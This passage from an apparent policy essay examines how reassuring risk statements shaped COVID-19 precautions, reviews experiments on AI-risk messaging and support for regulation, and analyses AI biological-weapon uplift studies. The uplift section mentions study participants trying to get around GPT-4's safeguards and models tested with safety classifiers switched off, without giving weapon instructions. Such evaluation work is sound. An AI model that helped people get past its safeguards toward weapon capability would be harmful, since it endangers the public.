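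On 14 February, the ECDC called the risk to people in Europe "currently low". A week later, Italy discovered an outbreak in Lombardy that had been spreading for weeks. Italy's testing rules had focused on people with links to China, and the doctor who found the first local patient had to go outside those rules to test him. The ECDC had published separate estimates for two situations, as a careful forecaster should, but Italy was in the worse one without knowing it. Conditional estimates are of limited use to people who can't tell which condition holds. On 2 March, the ECDC raised the risk level to "moderate to high".

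British ministers held their first emergency meeting about the virus on 24 January. Afterwards Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer and the government's senior medical adviser, said in *CMO for England statement on the Wuhan novel coronavirus* that the risk to the public remained low, though cases might well arrive. He added that the country was well prepared.

Six days later, he and his counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland raised the risk level from low to moderate so that governments would plan for a wider outbreak. The UK government's *Statement from the 4 UK Chief Medical Officers on novel coronavirus* said this did not mean the risk to individuals had changed. England's first two cases were announced the next morning, as Selbie (2020) reported in *Duncan Selbie's Friday Message*. The chief medical officers did not raise the level to high until 12 March. The government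 advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

### What "currently low" meant

These assessments mostly described how likely someone was at the time to meet an infected person. When few people are infected, that chance is small, even if infections are growing fast enough to make it large within weeks.

Take an invented epidemic in a country of 67 million people, where 100 people are infected today and the number doubles every three days.

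| Day | People infected | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1 in 650 |
| 45 | 3.3 million | 1 in 20 |

On day 0, an official is right to say that the current risk is low, but a resident who concludes from this that she can ignore the virus this season has mistaken a statement about the present for a forecast.

American officials did mention this limit. The medical news site Healio (2020) quoted Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, as saying on 27 January that "risk depends on exposure" and that the virus was not spreading in the community "right now". The CDC also wrote that nobody could yet tell how the situation in the United States would unfold.

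However, the qualifications were easy to leave out. MLO's *Officials say most Americans not at risk of coronavirus* (2020), an article for laboratory managers about the 28 January press conference, omitted both "immediate" and "currently" from its headline. The officials had encouraged a reading without those limits. Alex Azar, the health secretary, called the virus a potentially very serious threat but said that Americans "should not worry for their own safety". Following that advice requires some guess about the weeks ahead. Still, one headline does not show how many readers took the assessments as forecasts.

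Britain's two risk levels were even harder to interpret. In February, the University of Wolverhampton's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) described the risk to the public as moderate and the risk to individuals as low. Both could be true if the first covered what might happen to the country and the second covered what was happening to a typical person that week, but the notice did not explain the difference.

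On 25 February, Messonnier gave a forecast, telling reporters that the virus would spread in American communities at some point and that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. By then, an American could have heard from her agency both that the immediate risk was low and that severe disruption might be coming, and both statements would have been true.

### The ranking that put the United States first

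The day after Messonnier's warning, President Trump held up a chart at a White House press conference and told reporters that the United States was rated number one. The chart came from the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit had published in October 2019. The index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9.

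The index was less reassuring than the chart. Its main conclusion was that no country was fully prepared, and it ranked the United States 175th for access to healthcare. It measured a country's capacities, such as its number of laboratories, but could not measure whether leaders would use them in time.

The ranking probably did not make Trump confident, because he had already said on 22 January, five weeks before he showed the chart, that the virus was totally under control. In recorded interviews with the journalist Bob Woodward, he said in early February that the virus was deadlier than a severe flu, and in March that he had wanted to play it down to avoid a panic. If he meant what he told Woodward, he used the ranking to justify reassurance that he did not believe.

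Researchers disagree about whether the index predicted how countries would fare. Early comparisons found that high-scoring countries had not reported fewer deaths than others. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues, a team that included people who had worked on the index, adjusted for older populations and unreported deaths and found that better-prepared countries generally had lower excess mortality, with the United States as an exception. The ranking may therefore have been a reasonable guide on average but a bad one for the United States, the country that relied on it most publicly.

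### Why Britain lost February

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has examined why the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast acted late. Its chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the findings, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. She concluded that all four governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, "relying in part on misleading assurances" that the country was properly prepared.

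The assurances she criticised were about preparedness, so they are closer to a developer's claim that its safeguards work than to a forecast such as the superforecasters' 0.38%. A minister who believes a good plan is ready has less reason to build more testing capacity, even if he thinks a pandemic is likely.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives most weight to causes other than reassuring assessments. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says ministers did not realise how far the virus had spread because Britain had too little testing and surveillance. Assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care, and the widespread belief that the country was ready, "compounded" the problem. The summary also criticises the governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland for leaving too much to London, and describes a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of the UK government.

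Some of the UK's false confidence long predated COVID-19. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* recounts the inquiry's earlier finding that the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 had "lulled" the country into a false sense of security. Two years later, officials wrote an influenza plan that assumed a virus would spread and aimed to reduce its effects rather than stop it. They had taken reassurance from one mild pandemic, which was caused by a different disease from the one the country would face in 2020.

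The inquiry also blames individuals. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that the inquiry attributed his lack of urgency to optimism and other priorities as well as to misleading reassurances. openDemocracy's *Boris Johnson took no Covid updates during February 2020 half-term break* describes evidence that his staff gave him no information about the virus between 14 and 24 February. The BBC reports that the inquiry faulted Whitty for waiting for the World Health Organization to accept there was a pandemic before giving up on containing the virus.

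Low official estimates of the risk can't explain much of this delay. All four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would be infected. The chief medical officers had raised the risk level in January specifically to get ministers to plan. On 6 February, Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, told colleagues that the government's chief scientist had just said the virus was probably out of control and likely to sweep the world. Ministers who did little despite this information were complacent, and a higher risk level might not have led them to do more.

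Hallett cites modelling which suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. She also thinks that if the government had introduced its advice of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might conceivably have been unnecessary. The inquiry does not say how many of the 23,000 deaths would have been avoided if the health department had been more honest about its plans. Cummings, whom the inquiry criticises, dismissed its report as a mixture of cover-ups and rewritten history.

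### Two Fox News programmes

Economists have measured the effect of reassurance on the public more directly. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, compared the audiences of two evening programmes on Fox News, the conservative American channel. Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February. Sean Hannity played it down for most of that month and began to change his tone at the end. The two audiences were similar in age and politics, so comparing them is fairer than comparing Fox viewers with another channel's viewers.

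In early April, the researchers asked roughly 1,000 Fox viewers aged 55 or over when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by cancelling trips or keeping their distance. Hannity's viewers had done so four or five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier.

The researchers then compared counties. Those where Hannity's popularity relative to Carlson's was one standard deviation higher had about 30% more cases in mid-March and more than 20% more deaths two weeks later. People who already doubted the danger might have preferred Hannity, so the researchers looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with attitudes. People watch more television after dark, and Hannity's programme began at the same moment across the country, when the sun had set in some places but not in others. Counties where the timing favoured Hannity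 also had more cases and deaths.

A few days' delay could plausibly matter this much. If infections double every three days, a four-day delay multiplies them by about 2.5. Only some residents of a county watched either programme, though, and those viewers would have passed the virus to others.

The county results can't separate the effect of Hannity's reassurance from that of Carlson's warning. If Carlson had made his viewers more careful and Hannity had had no effect on his, counties that preferred Hannity would still have done worse. The survey helps because it compared each audience with other Fox viewers and found that Hannity's were slower to change their behaviour. But it relied on people's memories of when they had made those changes, weeks earlier.

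### President Bolsonaro's statements

In Brazil, the reassurance came from President Jair Bolsonaro. On 15 March 2020, he joined a crowd of supporters in the capital against medical advice. On 24 March, he told the nation on television that life should return to normal and compared the illness to a little flu.

Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2020), in *More Than Words*, used location data from about 60 million mobile phones to track how many people in each municipality stayed near home. They compared municipalities where Bolsonaro had won many votes in 2018 with those where he had won few. Social distancing followed similar trends in both groups before his statements, but afterwards it weakened in the municipalities that supported him relative to the others.

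The phones recorded what people did, which makes this stronger evidence than a survey of intentions. The main weakness is that something else might have affected Bolsonaro's strongholds at the same time, such as local leaders who shared his views, though the sudden change after his statements makes that less likely. The study also can't show how much of the effect came from lower estimates of the danger. Bolsonaro called the illness mild, but like De Bernardinis at L'Aquila, he also let people know which precaution they could drop. He told them to stop isolating, and some may have gone out from loyalty to him.

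### When a more frightening estimate weakened precautions

Lower estimates do not always make people less careful. *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw a low expert estimate of how many people a carrier infects, another saw a high one, and a control group saw neither.

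Participants had greatly overestimated how infectious the virus was, and the expert estimates partly corrected their beliefs. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to practise social distancing. The researchers called this the fatalism effect. People who think they will catch the virus whatever they do see little point in trying to avoid it.

This can be rational for someone who cares only about her own infection. Suppose a shop worker can't avoid 10 risky contacts a week, and is deciding whether to skip an eleventh by staying away from a party. Let *p* be the chance of infection at each contact. Skipping the party protects her only if the party would have infected her and none of the other contacts does, so it lowers her chance of infection by

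*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Chance of infection per contact | Chance of infection at work | Reduction from skipping the party |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5% | 40% | 3.0 percentage points |
| 30% | 97% | 0.8 percentage points |

If she learns that the chance per contact is 5% rather than 30%, the news is reassuring and gives her more reason to stay at home. If she then learns that it is 1%, she has less reason. The effect of a lower estimate therefore depends on what people believed before and on how much they think a precaution would help.

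The experiment measured only willingness and concerned only one feature of the virus. People may respond differently to news about how deadly the virus is. But the result fits Sheeran and colleagues' finding that warnings work better when people also learn that a precaution is effective, and it somewhat supports Véliz's claim that frightening forecasts make people freeze.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

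Rising cases and deaths contradicted the reassuring statements about COVID-19 within weeks. Hannity changed his tone, and the gap between the counties began to close in mid-March. A mistaken reassurance about AI could last much longer, because nobody will be able to check a forecast about human extinction by 2100 in the same way. There are AI incidents, such as the Hugging Face hack, but nobody can use them to project a catastrophe as epidemiologists can project an outbreak from its doubling time.

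Long-range AI forecasts specify a year, so readers are also less likely to misread them in the way they could misread the CDC's "currently." A statement that today's AI systems can't do serious harm is more like the CDC's summaries. It could be accurate when a company publishes it but a poor guide to the systems the company will release a year later, because capabilities have been growing fast.

The pandemic also differs from AI in who has to take precautions. Ordinary people affected the outcome of the pandemic by deciding whether to go out, so a television presenter could directly influence the number of deaths. A catastrophe caused by AI would depend mostly on what a few companies and governments do. The studies of Fox News and Bolsonaro are therefore less relevant to AI than the British inquiry, although the inquiry had no comparison group and had to reconstruct people's reasons from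 documents and testimony.

British ministers also had a worst-case scenario drawn from earlier pandemics, and by late February they could see hospitals filling in Italy, but they still acted too late. With AI, their successors may have no such precedents and no other country a few weeks ahead to show them what is coming.

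## Experiments on AI risk messages and support for regulation

Several researchers have tested how messages about AI risk affect people by varying an article's tone, its argument or the year in which it says advanced AI will arrive. No known experiment has told some people that the probability of an AI catastrophe is low and others that it is high. Most of the messages were meant to alarm people, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of the effect of a reassuring forecast.

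### Estimated risk, support for regulation and priority

Researchers in this field measure how likely people think a disaster is, whether they support regulation, and how much priority they give AI over other problems. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but one can be high while another is low. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. But only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. When asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

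On these figures, at least 48% of adults wanted regulation but did not think extinction within 50 years was even moderately likely. Some may have felt that even a slight chance justified regulation, and others were probably thinking of smaller harms. A low extinction estimate would give the second group little reason to change their minds.

### Headlines and articles about extinction

The largest experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

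The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger.

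Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article focuses on how people rated the risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, notes that their result does not show whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding or attention to regulation. The study's headlines about AI's benefits come closest to reassurance, but someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still think it dangerous.

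*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes an experiment comparing different tones, which Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One read a frightening article about AI catastrophes, another read a hopeful article about promising ways to prevent them, a third read a mixture of the two, and the control group read no article.

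The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Roniger thinks this was partly because the hopeful article's readers had more faith that regulation would work. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

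The hopeful article told people that a serious danger might be preventable, which is a reason to take precautions. It did not say that the risk was low. Only one article represented each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Roniger also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject for winning public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a forecast that extinction is unlikely would not change most people's reasons for wanting regulation.

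### Arguments that lowered people's estimates

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls, which found that people can become less worried after reading an argument that AI is dangerous. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the largest poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantially disempower people, then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate.

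When the pollsters listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split this uneven would happen about once in 80 times. In the largest poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. The pollsters concluded that the counterarguments had probably caused the difference. That seems likely, but they compared separate polls instead of randomly showing counterarguments to half the people in one poll.

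The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. The argument was that experts gave substantial credence to human extinction, "e.g. 5%". The median participant had started at 11%, and a reader of the post suggested that people had moved towards the experts' lower number. A figure meant as a warning may therefore have reassured people who had thought the risk was higher.

This experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a stated probability, but the test is weak. Only about 45 people read each argument, and nobody read a version with a different number. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the public's estimates change enormously with the answer format, so 0.38% could look reassuring or alarming depending on how people had been thinking about the risk.

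AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Campaigners who choose messages by asking people how convincing they find them could easily pick ones that do little to raise those estimates.

### Changing the date when advanced AI arrives

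The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the predicted date of "transformative AI" in an experiment with 2,440 American adults, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). One group read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, another by 2030 and a third by 2060. A control group read no prediction.

Taken together, the predictions made people more concerned about losing jobs to technology. They did not change support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. The earlier dates did not alarm people more than the later one. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 prediction by itself significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable.

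The experiment was about jobs, and people may respond differently to predictions of catastrophe. But it provides no evidence that officials could weaken support for regulation by telling the public that advanced AI is decades away.

### AI experts and a Harvard audience

AI researchers are closer than the general public to the people who decide on safety tests. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers, mostly academics. Each rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk.

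Survey participants became slightly more concerned after reading a passage, but the change was not statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Because the passages differed in both author and content, the study can't show whether a more respected source makes a warning more persuasive.

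The experts' answers before the reading are more informative. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so many experts evidently take the risks seriously even though they think others exaggerate them. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

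A talk at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had more effect on its audience. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented his case, and the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the topic raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the 10 self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

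The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to Soares, who was also one of the researchers. The researchers told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the answers are conditional on few new precautions and aren't comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The table compares the main results on the three outcomes. A dash means that the published account gives no result.

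| Study | Estimated risk or worry | Support for regulation or other policies | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rose after headlines about existential risk | – | – |
| Roniger | Rose most after the frightening article | Rose after all three articles | – |
| AI Impacts | Rose slightly; fell when counterarguments were listed | – | – |
| Menon and Zhang | Worry about jobs rose | No change | – |
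| Field | No significant change | – | No significant change |
| Kestin and Soares | Rose by 6 points | – | Rose slightly |

Only two of the six experiments report results on policy views. In one, support rose along with estimated risk, and in the other, people became more worried but didn't change their views on policy.

### Why support has little room to rise

Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement could therefore rise by at most 7 points, and it rose by 3. But the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, so counting only how many people agree can hide a change in how strongly they agree.

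Support for regulation is also high among the wider public. Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* found in 2023 that 63% of US respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. An alarming message can't win over people who already agree, and the remaining opponents may object for reasons unrelated to risk, such as distrust of government. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli's *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they considered existing rules adequate.

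With support at 70%, a reassuring message could lower it much further than an alarming message could raise it. The small effects of alarming messages therefore don't show that reassuring ones would have small effects too, and researchers would have to test reassuring messages to find out.

### Why polls don't show what officials will do

People can support regulation in a poll without giving anything up, and pollsters rarely ask what they would sacrifice for it. "Regulation" may also mean a warning label to one person and a ban to another. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 72% of adults said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. An official might reasonably conclude that few of them would change their vote over AI.

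Public attention seems to influence officials, but only on some subjects. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff compared how the American public and federal policymakers discussed AI over time. Policymakers' attention to AI tended to follow public discussion of it only when that discussion was about the economy, and not when it was about ethics.

Officials also have their own views, which depend on their party. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who expected AI's long-term impact to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Much else changed in that year, so the surveys can't show that one increase caused the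 other.

In 2023, 84% of Democratic officials and 68% of Republican officials supported regulation, although the two parties expected broadly similar effects from AI. Roniger found a sharper split among her participants, with Republicans seeing more risk than Democrats but supporting regulation less. An official's risk estimate alone may therefore be a poor predictor of their vote. But 52% of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which could make them more open to outside forecasts.

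*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest described only the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting how many recipients clicked on links or signed up for and attended an online seminar. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Emails about ethics got as much engagement as emails about economic competition.

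This result is more useful than a stated opinion because the lawmakers' offices were making real choices about how to use their time. But clicking a link shows interest in a subject, not support for a bill, and an assistant may have clicked it rather than the lawmaker.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether reassuring forecasts weaken precautions, researchers would have to show different estimates to people who make real decisions and then record what they did. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, has already done something similar by giving randomly chosen state legislators research about pending bills. For AI, researchers could choose bills that require safety tests and send each legislator one of four briefings, identical except for the forecast:

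1. The first gives no estimate.
2. The second gives a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.
3. The third gives a 3% chance of the same event.
4. The fourth gives two estimates, one if the bill passes and one if it fails.

Both single figures are medians from the 2022 tournament, so the experiment would not need invented numbers. The briefings should attribute each to "a group of forecasters", because crediting one to superforecasters and the other to AI experts would test the effect of the source as well as the number. Forecasters would have to produce the paired estimates for each bill.

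If legislators who saw 0.38% supported the bill less than those who saw 3%, the low figure might have reassured the first group or the high figure might have alarmed the second. Only a comparison with legislators whose briefing had no estimate could show which had happened. The paired briefing tests a remedy for the conditional-estimate error. If 0.38% alone weakened support but the pair did not, forecasters could prevent much of the harm by publishing estimates in pairs.

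A week later, the researchers would ask legislators to give their own risk estimate, say what they thought of the bill, and divide a fixed budget between AI and other problems. Over the following months, the researchers would record votes, amendments, funding, and which legislators quoted the forecast in speeches. If legislators quoted the low figure often but voted no differently, they were probably using it to justify decisions made for other reasons.

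Suppose half of the legislators given no estimate would vote for the bill, and the low figure reduces this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 1,560 legislators in each group, or 6,240 altogether. That is most of the state legislators in the United States, and they would be voting on different bills. Detecting a drop of 10 points would require only about 385 per group. Legislators also talk to one another, so some would hear about figures missing from their own briefings. Giving every legislator in a state the same briefing would reduce this problem but leave only 50 states to compare.

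There are too few companies building the most advanced AI to run a similar experiment on them. Researchers could instead send the briefings to managers at the many companies that buy AI systems, and record how thoroughly each company tested a system before using it. They could also ask AI researchers to make a hypothetical decision. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used this method for a different question. It asked AI researchers and the public whether they would support a project if they believed its AI model had experiences of its own, and varied what they read about safeguards. A hypothetical study is much easier to arrange, but people may be more or less willing to cut tests when the product is real.

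If reassuring forecasts weaken precautions, the experiment could do harm. Researchers could limit this by starting with small, reversible decisions, such as whether to request an independent safety review, and by sending everyone all the estimates before any final vote.

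## Developers' assurances and findings of "no meaningful uplift"

Legislators have already had to judge more specific reassurances than the superforecasters' 0.38%. AI developers sometimes announce that a new model gives no meaningful uplift, usually to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with not using it. Researchers can test such a claim now, unlike a forecast for 2100, because the model already exists.

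### How an uplift study works

To measure uplift, researchers give people a task and randomly assign half of them to use the AI system and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. If the group with the AI system does better by more than chance would explain, the system probably made the difference. For example, if 12% of people succeed with the system and 8% without it, the uplift is 4 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

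The comparison with the internet matters because much dangerous information is already public, and a chatbot that only repeats it adds little danger. Researchers can't let volunteers make a weapon, so they test a safer substitute, such as writing a plan or doing laboratory work with a harmless virus.

### Two studies of plans and one of laboratory work

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported one of the first such studies, conducted for RAND. Teams of three researchers played terrorists and spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond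 the models of summer 2023, but added that they had not measured how far.

Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating this finding as conclusive. An extra team of experienced chatbot users scored almost twice as high as comparable teams, so differences between the teams could easily have hidden an effect of the chatbots.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it. The difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. This correction reduces false positives but also makes a real effect easier to miss. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that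 the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also said that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

The students used the ordinary version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards, whereas the biologists had a version that answered dangerous questions. The students' result therefore holds only while the safeguards work.

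As people passed on the findings of both studies, they dropped the qualifications. One forum post was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots). A newsletter used the headline *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, although its text mentioned slight increases. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was planning further tests with OpenAI, described the result more accurately as a mild uplift on written tasks.

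In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a laboratory test from the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Of the participants, 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

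Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and more of the AI group's members reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

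After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would be a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but here the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help.

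### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A finding of no significant difference means that chance could explain the observed difference, not that the true difference is zero. Nine successes among 153 people are very little evidence. The trial's results on the core tasks alone are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a standard two-sided test with groups of 76 and 77 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the rate to about 22%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, so the rate with AI would need to reach about 20%. They had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.4%, a factor of 1.42, they would have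 needed about 1,500 people in each group.

A result like this should move a careful reader only a little. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Take a minister who thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it has no effect. If it doubles them, the trial had a 64% chance of finding nothing significant, and if it has no effect, about 95%. Once she learns that the result was not significant, her estimate for the doubling should fall from 50% to

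0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.

If she also learns that the AI group did slightly worse, it should fall to about 30%.

However, the trial is good evidence against the most alarming claim about these models. About 95% of the people who had them still failed, so the models did not make the work easy for a novice with eight weeks to do it.

Even a modest uplift could matter if the possible loss is large. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers with only the internet have a one in 10,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, and a 1.42-fold uplift would add 42 more. A government could reasonably pay to prevent those deaths, although a trial of 153 people would probably not detect the uplift.

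### Why a result expires when the next model comes out

An uplift study tests particular models, which developers soon replace. Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the researchers published their results another six months later. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst AI could do. More specialised biology tools make fewer errors, and novices may get better at using AI.

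A finding that a model gives novices no help goes out of date sooner than a finding that it gives substantial help, because newer models are usually more capable. It applies only to the model tested and weaker ones. If a model does give substantial help, its successors probably will too, unless developers add better safeguards.

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the documents released with new models. Some of their assurances became more cautious in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it said it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and it added safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company claimed to have proved that its model was dangerous.

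A developer can accurately summarize Hong and colleagues' results on the core tasks as either "we found no significant uplift" or "we cannot rule out that AI makes success 2.6 times as likely". An official who hears only the first statement may see no need for a precaution that they might insist on if they heard only the second.

No published laboratory trial is known to have repeated the comparison with models released in 2026. In an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says there is less open research on biological and chemical risks than on cyberattacks, and that nobody knows what the models could do if someone drew out their full abilities. He mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about making substances such as ricin. The case suggests that some attackers turn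 to AI, but not that it helped them more than a search engine would have.

### How the findings reached policymakers

The US government reviewed the evidence in 2024 while deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run it without the developer's supervision. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department telecommunications agency, discusses tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It states that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with the internet.

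That claim went beyond the evidence. The sentence's only note gives a possible counterexample, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Nearby notes cite the RAND study, but its failure to find a significant difference between a dozen or so teams does not show that no model offers uplift. OpenAI had also reported a possible mild uplift six months earlier.

NTIA was more careful in its recommendation. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. This was a sound reading of the studies, but NTIA also recognised that evidence of danger might appear only after developers had released a dangerous model. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting before an irreversible step applies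 to releasing a model at least as much as to restricting one.

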